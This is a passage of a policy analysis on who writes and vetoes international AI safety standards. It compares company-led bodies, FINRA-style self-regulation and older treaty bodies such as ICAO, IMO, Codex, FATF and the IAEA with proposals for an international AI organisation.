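| Agreement or body | Status | Companies involved | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founded in 2023 | Four founders; Amazon and Meta joined later | Members may ignore its reports |
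| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary and legally unenforceable |
| Paris joint text | Signature announced on 9 November 2026 | Seven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | No sanctions announced |
| OpenAI's international standards | Proposed on 21 September 2026 | OpenAI | None yet |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Reported plan | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not set out |

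#### Bodies and texts that exist

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in July 2023. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can join. The founders promised a charter and an executive board but did not announce a voting rule. The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as how to assess a model's biological capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This work helps developers learn from each other and gives their engineers a common position to take into SC 42. Developers do not have to follow the reports.

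The White House accord is more specific about how a company should run itself. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He called the accord morally binding. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns a company's procedures rather than the safety of its models. It has no formal link to any standards organisation.

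In November, French President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting on AI security with governments and seven developers. According to Libnanews (2026), the developers promised to share information about known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable for these promises and no penalty for breaking them.

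A public directory could be the most useful part of the Paris text because it would let outsiders compare what developers report. But the comparison would mean little without a common test method, and only the developers would have the information needed to decide which results are too sensitive to publish.

The governments at the meeting did not promise to adopt a single set of rules. Libnanews reports that Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to advance international standards through the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it would avoid the worst gaps in membership. But it works by consensus, so any of the three could keep a standard out of its conclusions.

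#### Proposals and reported plans

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI proposed international standards for AI, with a focus on self-improving systems, which help to build their own successors. It asked the US government to lead the work. Much of this development takes place inside the company before any release, so existing standards for finished products do not cover it well. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards.

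An American-led effort would suit OpenAI in some ways. Its engineers could advise their own government instead of persuading 49 P-members, and the first text might appear much sooner. But foreign governments would have no assured vote and would have to decide whether to adopt a standard that another state and its companies had written. Western governments might object to a WAICO standard for the same reason.

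OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also considered forming their own standards body. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) covered the idea in mid-September. By the end of the month, more details had emerged, but only from anonymous sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's outlet had not verified the report.

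The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders have not explained how they would enforce these standards or vote on them. If the three companies had equal votes and decisions had to be unanimous, each could veto any test that its own model might fail. If two votes were enough, Google and Anthropic could impose a test on OpenAI, but OpenAI could leave unless a law or contract prevented it.

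Stan also reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This makes it harder to accuse them of designing the body to escape the government, but it would still be a self-regulator with no public supervisor.

### The case for company-led standards

Speed is the clearest advantage. SC 42 and JTC 21 take years to produce a standard, while three companies that already test their own models could agree on a common procedure in months and revise it when a new kind of model appears.

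A company body would also not struggle to find experts, which SC 42 sometimes does, and it could look at confidential results. If OpenAI found that a common test missed a way of stealing data, it might tell two competitors under a confidentiality agreement, but it would never tell 49 national delegations.

The companies can also test their own unreleased models without negotiating access. A company body could therefore try a draft standard on real systems before adopting it, whereas most national bodies would have to guess whether it works. These are good reasons to let developers write the first version of a test method, provided that others can check and change it.

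#### The case against

The same reasons are much weaker for limits. Suppose the three founding companies have to set the highest acceptable rate at which a model helps with a cyberattack, and each knows roughly how its next model will score. If the best model scores 2 per cent and the worst 6 per cent, a limit of 3 per cent would delay at least one of them, while a limit of 7 per cent would delay none. The companies would have an obvious reason to choose 7 per cent, and the public would have no vote.

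The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published several proposals in June and July for institutions that *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) calls "pre-designed by the regulated". The proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers. Görgen is not a neutral observer, since he has advised the industry ministry of Brazil, a founder of WAICO. But his point does not depend on his neutrality, because a company that writes the rules for its own product has a conflict of interest however honest its engineers are. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

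Established companies can also harm competitors by writing a standard that only they can easily meet. For example, if a rule required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model after release, no company that lets people download its models could comply. The rule might have a real safety purpose, since no one can recall a downloaded copy. But it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had mattered more.

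This has happened in other industries. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost 394 to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour.

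The case offers excluded AI developers some hope, because a private standards body has no general exemption from antitrust law. But the manufacturer waited eight years for the ruling, and in the meantime builders that followed the code had a reason to buy steel. An AI developer that could not sell its model for that long would probably go out of business before the Supreme Court ruled.

### FINRA and its public supervisor

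FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who pay for it. The planned Standards Authority would share those features, but much of FINRA's power comes from the government.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join | No law would require a developer to join |
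| Approval of rules | A federal agency reviews them, usually after public comment | No public body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the federal agency, then the courts | Not set out |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. If FINRA's member firms wanted a rule that let them hide a fee from customers, FINRA would have to file the rule with the SEC, which would normally publish it for comment and could then reject it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules and withdraw its registration. People from outside the industry hold more seats on FINRA's board than people from inside it.

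Self-regulation can fail even with a public supervisor. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and many dealers avoided the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices in many shares at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police these dealers and for giving them too much influence. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on supervision over five years.

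The Nasdaq case is a stronger argument against an AI body formed by companies than against FINRA's model. The self-regulator yielded to its members despite its strong legal powers, and a public agency had to correct it. If the Standards Authority yielded to its founders, no agency would be responsible for noticing or have the power to order a correction.

Public supervision also protects a firm from its competitors. In the late 1950s the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas securities dealer, Harold Silver, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this broke antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. Congress later gave the SEC that power. If the Standards Authority refused to certify an AI developer, the developer would be in a similar position to Silver, and its main remedy would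 be a lawsuit.

American courts may also require a private body with real power to have a government supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private organisation cannot put a firm out of business without government review. Congress therefore could not simply make membership of the Standards Authority compulsory and leave the three founders in charge.

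A voluntary body would avoid that objection but have trouble enforcing its rules. It could expel a developer that released a dangerous model, but the developer could keep selling the model. Expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments required membership. If they did, the founders could in practice block developers from selling to those customers, still with no public agency reviewing their decisions.

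The companies have their own reason to want a supervisor, since an agreement between competitors to hold back products until they pass a common test could break antitrust law. Courts have allowed some otherwise illegal arrangements between brokers because the SEC oversees those arrangements. Without an equivalent agency for AI, the Standards Authority's lawyers might advise it to publish test methods and let each company decide on its own when a model is safe enough to release.

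Even under full federal supervision, the authority would be a national body. The SEC protects American investors and answers to Congress, and other countries have their own regulators for brokers. An AI model that passes a test in California may be available in Kenya or Brazil the same day. The Kenyan and Brazilian governments could refuse to recognise the authority's certificate, but they would have no vote on what the test required.

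## How older international bodies divide the power to block

Governments created international bodies to agree rules for aircraft, ships, food, money and nuclear material, which all crossed borders long before AI models did. In most of these bodies, a state that loses a vote on a rule can decline to follow it. Where states cannot opt out, they usually want a veto before they agree to join.

### Aviation: opting out in the open

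The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for pilots' licences, aircraft safety and air traffic control. Its founding treaty, *The Chicago Convention* (1944), gives the main decision on these standards to a Council. The members elect the Council every three years and must give adequate representation on it to the states of chief importance in air transport.

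An ICAO standard needs the votes of two thirds of the Council. ICAO then sends it to all member states, and it takes effect within about three months, or later if the Council sets a longer period, unless a majority of the states register disapproval. ICAO (2026) announced in June that the Council would grow from 36 members to 40. ATCNews' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026) gives November as the date for electing the extra four. With 40 members, adoption takes 27 votes, so 14 members can block a standard. If the Council adopts it, 97 states would have to disapprove in time to stop it.

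No state has a formal veto over the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but any state can opt out of a standard without permission. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must tell ICAO how its own practice differs. ICAO then informs the other states.

Opting out of a standard can still limit where a state's pilots and aircraft may fly. States have to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. If a pilot falls short of a standard, the licence has to list the shortcomings, and the pilot may fly abroad only with the permission of each state entered.

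ICAO's language rules show how this works. In 1996 a Saudi and a Kazakh airliner collided near Delhi, killing 349 people, and investigators concluded that the Kazakh crew's poor English had contributed. In 2003 the Council adopted minimum language levels for pilots and controllers, to apply from March 2008. Many states were not ready by then. ICAO's Assembly asked them to publish plans to comply, and the other states to admit their pilots without special permission for up to three years. The late states did not stop the standard, and most of their pilots could keep flying abroad, but passengers waited longer for its full protection.

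A country with a large market can make the consequences of failing to meet international standards much more serious. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. The US did not need an ICAO vote to impose this penalty.

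Flying has become far safer since 1944, but better engines, navigation and national regulation all contributed, so accident figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from ICAO's standards.

### Shipping: silence counts as acceptance

Under the older treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, often two thirds, had accepted it. A government could therefore help block an amendment simply by not acting on it. According to IMO, this requirement led to long delays. Governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

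The treaty that replaced it in 1974, SOLAS, introduced **tacit acceptance**, under which silence counts as agreement. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, which is open to every party to the treaty, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The parties then have two years to object, or another period of at least one year if the committee chooses, according to the treaty text on the legal database i-law.

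South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, which reproduces the treaty, gives the two ways to stop an amendment at this stage. Either more than a third of the parties must object, or the objecting parties' merchant fleets must together make up at least half the world's tonnage. If the treaty had 150 parties, the first test would require 51 objections. The second could require far fewer, because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage and would need only one or two more large registries to join them.

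A technical amendment normally does not bind a state that objected to it, even after it enters into force for everyone else. But if a state opts out of a rule on lifeboats, its ships may still have to follow the rule to enter the ports of states that apply it.

Tacit acceptance can be fast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, which entered into force 19 months later. Changes to IMO's own constitution still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of its members. One such change, on the status of a committee (IMO, 1991), took 17 years to enter into force. Another, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* dates to 1993, took nine years.

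#### A carbon price that never reached adoption

Tacit acceptance makes an amendment harder to block only after governments have adopted it. In April 2025 IMO's environment committee approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for cleaner fuel and charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). When the committee met to adopt the framework that October, Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49.

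The delay needed only a simple majority, but adoption would have needed two thirds. Supporters were still far from two thirds in spring 2026. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports a count by University College London researchers, in which 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it. If those 110 countries had split the same way in a vote on adoption, supporters would have been 15 short of the 74 votes needed.

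Even if the framework had been adopted, it might still have been blocked, because the pollution treaty it would amend has a similar tonnage test. In *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, Schuler (2026) reports that the US government counted Liberia and Panama among its partners. Those two countries alone register about 30 per cent of the world's tonnage.

In December 2026 the committee again put off a decision. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it approved a weaker text instead. Governments will negotiate further in April 2027, and the rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned.

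IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue could make it harder to agree later on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Eight states, most of them oil producers, had made a similar case for consensus (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). Dominguez has a point, because the states that register ships have to enforce the rules on them. But the treaty does not require consensus, and waiting for it gives opponents of a carbon price more control over the text than their votes would. The delay also matters because owners are ordering new ships now, and large ships last about 25 years.

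The same committee can act quickly when fewer governments object. In spring 2026 it adopted limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, which will enter into force in September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). The procedure was the same, so the voting rule alone does not explain the carbon deadlock.

Some evidence suggests that IMO's rules work. Oil tankers had about 79 medium or large spills a year in the 1970s and about 6 a year in the 2010s. IMO's rules were not the only cause of the decline, because the United States required double hulls on new tankers in 1990, before IMO did, and any tanker owner who wanted American business had to comply.

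### Food: a limit that passed by two votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set it up in 1963. Its members try to reach consensus, but if they fail they can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast.

Codex standards are voluntary, but WTO law favours countries that follow these and other international standards. A country may set stricter food safety rules only if it has a scientific justification.

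Codex used its majority rule for ractopamine, a drug that farmers feed to pigs and cattle to make their meat leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted an international limit on residues in meat, which would help their exports. The EU and China banned the drug. When the members failed to agree in 2011, the US trade office (USTR) and the Department of Agriculture blamed political considerations in a joint statement.

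The members voted a year later, and WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports 69 votes for the limits, 67 against and seven abstentions. Independent scientists had concluded that residues at those levels would not affect human health. If one supporter had voted no, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed. An ISO or IEC draft with so many votes against it would have failed by a wide margin.

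Such votes are rare. All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012) quotes the head of the American Feed Industry Association, who called the ractopamine vote only the third in Codex's 49 years. The EU's governments objected to the result and also, in conclusions published by 3tres3 (2012), regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by a margin of two votes when consensus was one of its basic principles.

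The EU kept its ban, and Russia stopped importing most American meat over ractopamine in early 2013, a few months after the vote. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that the limits made such bans easier to challenge. They did not oblige anyone to buy the meat.

A country that opts out of an international standard may face trade penalties, as an older dispute over beef shows. In 1995 Codex adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The EU banned hormone-treated beef, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO. They won in 1998, mainly because the EU had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. When the EU kept the ban, the United States imposed extra duties on about $117 million of European exports a year, until a 2009 deal gave American farmers a larger quota for beef raised without hormones.

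Codex has been slow even with majority voting. In 2012 its members put another growth drug, zilpaterol, on the list for scientific evaluation, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). They did not adopt limits for it until 2023, after another vote.

### Financial crime: consensus among members, pressure on everyone

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It recommends measures such as requiring banks to identify the real owners of companies that open accounts. All members sit in its decision-making body, the Plenary, which decides by consensus, according to FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019).

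FATF members promise to implement its recommendations in full, with no right to opt out. Experts from other countries then review each member's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes the results. It may put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means closer monitoring, or its "black list" of high-risk countries.

FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists put pressure on countries through banks elsewhere. FATF's *Public Statement June 2019* (2019), for example, urged all governments to have their banks ask customers with Iranian business why they are making their transactions, and monitor them more closely. A bank may decide that serving such customers is no longer worth the extra work.

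The mandate does not define consensus, but consensus does not seem to give each member a veto. In February 2018 the United States and several European members wanted to put Pakistan on the grey list. China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly objected at first. China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections, and the listing went ahead although Turkey still opposed it. Turkey was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa, another member, was on it from 2023 to 2025.

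A few large members together can probably block a decision. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but Ukraine's repeated requests to put Russia on the black list failed, reportedly because other large emerging economies opposed them.

FATF can also change its rules quickly. It extended them to cryptocurrency businesses in October 2018 and adopted the detailed requirements eight months later.

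#### About 200 jurisdictions and 40 members

IFC Review's *FATF* (2019) reports that 205 jurisdictions had committed to FATF's core standards and agreed to peer review, although only 36 countries and two regional organisations were members. FATF now has 40 members, 38 of them countries or territories. More than 160 jurisdictions therefore follow rules without having their own seat when FATF makes the final decision.

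Critics see FATF as a rich countries' club making rules for everyone else. FATF can answer that other countries agreed to follow its standards, but a country that refused would risk being treated as a danger to the financial system. In October 2024 FATF added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon to its grey list, and none of them was a member. The Paypers reports that FATF invited Senegal and the Cayman Islands to take part in discussions as guests at the same meeting.

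Most non-members of FATF belong to regional bodies, which take part in its work as associate members and help develop its standards. FATF also lists its own members, as it did with Turkey and South Africa. Neither fact fully answers the criticism, because a small country can speak through its regional body and still have no part in the consensus.

The pressure appears to be real, though researchers disagree about its size. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Earlier work by Donato Masciandaro and colleagues found no general effect of FATF's lists on international bank flows. The effect is hard to isolate because listed countries often have other problems that drive investors away.

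FATF has clearly changed laws. By its own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Its effect on crime is much less clear. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A government can pass a law to leave the grey list and then do little to enforce it.

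### Nuclear energy: voluntary safety, compulsory inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate systems for preventing nuclear accidents and for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. States have accepted far more control under the weapons system.

IAEA safety standards cover subjects such as reactor design. Specialists draft them, committees of national regulators review them, and member states normally have 120 days to comment. A commission of senior regulators must then endorse the text. The Director General can approve detailed guides, but safety requirements also need approval from the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can decide by majority, though it prefers consensus.

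No state can veto an IAEA safety standard, but the standards bind only states that have agreed to follow them, for example in return for the agency's help with a project. Many governments copy the standards into national law. Outside experts review a country's reactors or its regulator only if the government invites them.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose parties include states with and without nuclear power plants. The amendment would have legally required new plants to be designed to avoid releases that contaminate land for years, and existing plants to move towards the same goal. The United States and other countries opposed it. In February 2015 the parties dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. A month later the IAEA's Board approved revised safety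 requirements that also call for plants to be designed to practically eliminate large releases of radiation, but states could disregard these too.

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept them. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the state's records. These checks cover only what happens to the material, so a badly designed or badly run plant could pass them.

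The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find a state in breach by majority vote and report it to the UN Security Council. It reported Iran in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board reported Syria in 2011 by 17 votes to 6, but the Security Council took no action because Russia and China were opposed, and any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions.

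Inspectors have discovered or confirmed several violations, but safeguards have limits. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the Board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can choose whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. In July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. It was legally required to admit them but could still block their work in practice.

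### The choice between a veto and an opt-out

| Body | Who votes | Can one state block? | Can a state opt out? | Cost of not complying | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Two thirds of the Council; a majority of all states can disapprove | No | Yes, by notifying ICAO | Other states may turn away its aircraft or pilots | Language rules: adopted in 2003, applied from 2008 |
| IMO, technical rules | Two thirds of the parties voting; a third of parties or half of tonnage can object | No | Usually, by objecting in time | Its ships may have trouble in foreign ports | Security rules: 19 months from adoption to force |
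| Codex | All members, by majority if consensus fails | No | Yes | Its import bans are harder to defend at the WTO | Zilpaterol limits: 11 years |
| FATF | Members, by consensus | Apparently not | No | Listing, and possibly less foreign investment | Cryptocurrency rules: 8 months |
| IAEA safety standards | Board of Governors, by majority | No | Yes | Usually only criticism | Post-Fukushima revision: 4 years |
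| IAEA safeguards | Board of Governors, by majority | Not in the Board; five states can veto UN sanctions | Only by staying out of the treaty or leaving it | Report to the Security Council and possible sanctions | Wider inspections: 6 years, and each state must accept them |

A government that joins an international body risks being outvoted. It will worry less if it can ignore decisions it dislikes, so a body in which no member can block decisions tends to need an opt-out. If decisions bind every member, a government has more reason to demand a veto, or at least a consensus rule.

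ICAO, Codex and the IAEA's safety standards fit this pattern well. The Swiss proposal is the best single test because governments considered similar goals in binding and voluntary form within weeks and accepted only the voluntary version. IMO formally fits, but a shipping state gains less from a right to opt out when other countries control the ports. This may be one reason opponents of the carbon price fought so hard to stop it before adoption.

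FATF fits the pattern less well. Its members gave up the opt-out and decide by consensus, as expected, but apparently one member cannot block a decision alone. More than 160 other jurisdictions have neither an opt-out nor a seat. They accept this because their banks need to do business with banks in New York, London and other centres that FATF's members control. A state gets a veto or an opt-out when the others need its agreement, and FATF's members did not need the agreement of non-members such as Angola.

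Nuclear safeguards also reflect unequal bargaining power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member to accept inspections except the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. Those five can also veto any UN sanctions.

An opt-out does more harm when other states cannot protect themselves from its effects. A country can turn away aircraft that fall short of ICAO's standards or meat that contains ractopamine, but it cannot keep out the carbon dioxide from a ship that never enters its ports. States would often be similarly exposed if another country opted out of a limit on dangerous AI capabilities. For example, if a developer's home state opted out of a limit on how much AI models can help with cyberattacks, other countries could ban the developer's model from their markets, but an attacker abroad could still use it against their hospitals.

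## Proposals for a dedicated AI standards body and the veto each would create

Researchers and former officials have proposed several international bodies that would set safety standards only for AI. The proposals differ most in how much power they give the states with the strongest AI industries. These states also have the most to lose from a strict standard.

Suppose a government proposes a ban on deploying AI models that give serious help to people making biological weapons. Most states support it, but the United States opposes it because the ban would probably cover an American developer's next model, which would also keep that model from scientists who develop vaccines. The table shows whether the United States could stop the ban under each design, and what force the ban would have if it passed.

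| Design | Could the United States stop the ban? | Force if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A body that certifies states, with majority voting | No | Members restrict trade with states that do not enact it |
| A core group that decides by consensus, with permanent American and Chinese seats | Yes | The same, if the core group agrees to list a state that breaks it |
| A coalition that starts without the United States and China | Not by voting | The ban applies in members' markets |
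| Warning signs that the United States and China agree in advance | Yes, until it signs | Each state pauses the work it promised to pause |
| Votes weighted by the size of a state's AI industry | Probably | Peer review and pressure from markets |
| A government veto over basic ethical standards only | Yes | Depends on national laws |
| Equal chambers for governments, developers and civil society | Only with allies | Depends on national laws |
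| A United Nations standards exchange | It would have nothing to stop | None |

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed plan for an International AI Organization, modelled on the bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. The organization would write minimum standards and certify the states that met them. Companies would normally deal only with their own national regulators, so a state with leading developers would not have to let foreign inspectors see those developers' secrets.

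To earn a certificate, a state would have to pass the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system as one way to do this. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a threshold that regulators would adjust as training methods improved. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would not be allowed to provide computing power to unlicensed developers. Under the ban in the example, the American regulator would have to refuse permission to deploy the model.

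Members would pressure uncertified states by refusing to import products that relied on AI from those states. If the United States had no certificate, a German hospital could not buy diagnostic software built on an American model, even if a French company had written the rest of it. Members could also stop selling chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

In a stronger version of the plan, a state keeps its certificate only if it imposes these restrictions itself. Governments often leave punishing a rule-breaker to each other, because whichever one acts bears the burden. In this version, every member's law would already contain the restrictions, and governments could avoid them only by agreeing to change the rules. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the restrictions could become voluntary again or disappear.

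The organisation's board would include states with leading AI industries, other states, technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving places for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. A reserved place would not itself carry a veto, so if the board also copied the IAEA's majority voting, its other members could outvote the United States on the biological-weapons ban. It would then have to enact the ban or do without a certificate.

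That might be enough to keep it from joining. The 2023 paper notes that some states may stay out without extra influence, and lists weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to provide it. It leaves the choice to the founders.

### Trager's 2026 proposal

Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, published a newer version of the plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December (Trager 2026). Under this version, governments would found the body with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, without negotiating a treaty. FATF began this way, with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. Trager thinks governments could build an AI equivalent within months.

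A declaration would also avoid a veto in the US Senate. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can defeat one. A president can sign a declaration without the Senate, but a later president can withdraw from it just as easily.

The members would then adopt common standards. Trager suggests these could include a ban on developing models that pose serious biological risks, which goes further than the example's ban on deployment. The standards could also require outside safety assessments and strict supervision wherever AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement.

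Both the standards and the laws that implement them would be public. The organisation could read American laws and executive orders, instead of sending inspectors, to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. To check whether companies obeyed those rules, it could use data from the firms that supply their computing power.

The organisation would certify states that met its standards and list those that did not. Members could refuse to buy AI products whose supply chains ran through a listed state, and refuse to sell that state chips, cloud computing or their most capable models. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. States that complied would have easier access to models, computing power and trade deals.

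### What the core group could block

A core group would take the organisation's decisions by consensus, and the United States and China would have permanent seats in it. Both countries would have to follow the standards like everyone else.

The permanent seats would guarantee that the United States and China took part in every decision, but the consensus rule would give them the power to stop one. As in ISO, a chair might note a small state's objection and carry on. But the founders would have offered the United States and China permanent seats because the organisation needed them, so it is hard to imagine a chair overriding either one, and each would have something very close to a formal veto.

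The United States could therefore stop the biological-weapons ban. It might not have to object openly, because supporters who expected a refusal could propose something milder, such as a duty to publish the results of biological tests. China could do the same to a standard that threatened a Chinese developer, so the two states that most need to be restrained would be the hardest to restrain without their consent.

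Consensus could also protect core group members after a standard had passed. If the core group had to agree before listing a state, the United States could accept the ban, fail to enforce it and then block its own listing. FATF has listed its own members, including Turkey, but offending Turkey is less risky for other governments than offending the United States.

The founders could limit this problem by excluding the accused state from decisions about itself. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum of European and North American states, agreed that it could act against a member in serious breach of its commitments without that member's consent. It suspended Yugoslavia that July. Under a similar rule the United States could not block its own listing, although one loyal ally in the core group still could. The rule would not help to pass the ban itself,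 because no state would yet be in breach.

Every extra member of the core group would make agreement harder, because a country that asked for a seat in order to be heard would also gain the power to block standards. Suppose each member would accept nine out of ten proposed standards and their objections were unrelated. A core group of three would agree on about 73 per cent of proposals (0.9³), and a group of ten on about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Real governments influence each other and often object to the same things, so the drop would probably be smaller.

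#### After adoption, the veto protects the standard

A consensus rule makes a standard hard to repeal as well as hard to adopt. If the United States accepted the ban under one president, a later president could not remove it from the organisation's rules without China's agreement. The later president could still stop enforcing the ban at home, but the United States would then be breaking a standard still in force and would risk a listing.

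The proposal is weakest when standards need updating. A ban on models that give "serious help" needs a test that defines serious help, and developers' methods will change faster than the definition. Trager wants the organisation to revise its standards promptly after new incidents, as FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But FATF's members wanted much the same thing at the time. In the AI organisation, a state that regretted accepting the ban could leave it in place and block every improvement to the test until it no longer detected any of the models the ban was meant to cover.

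The founders could let the core group adopt the ban by consensus and let experts update its test by majority vote. But the United States might then refuse the ban because it could not control later changes to the test.

### The case for giving both states a veto

The United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's computing power for AI. If neither joined, the organisation's members could easily agree on a ban, but few of the models the ban targeted would come from their territory. Both states could also obstruct an organisation they saw as hostile. A veto would assure each that the other could not use the organisation to hold back its industry.

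A veto also does less harm when the states that hold it want the same result. Neither the United States nor China would gain if a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, and in November 2026 Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint guardrails. Both governments might accept in principle a ban on AI models helping with biological weapons, and disagree only about how to test for it.

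Singer (2026), who directs research on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is less hopeful. In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, he argues that the United States and China cannot yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious, let alone how to manage them. He also warns that a policy limited to what they can agree on today could become obsolete as the technology changes, though he thinks doing nothing would be worse. The risk of obsolescence is a problem for any body that works by consensus, especially if it also needs consensus for every update.

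#### Would they join?

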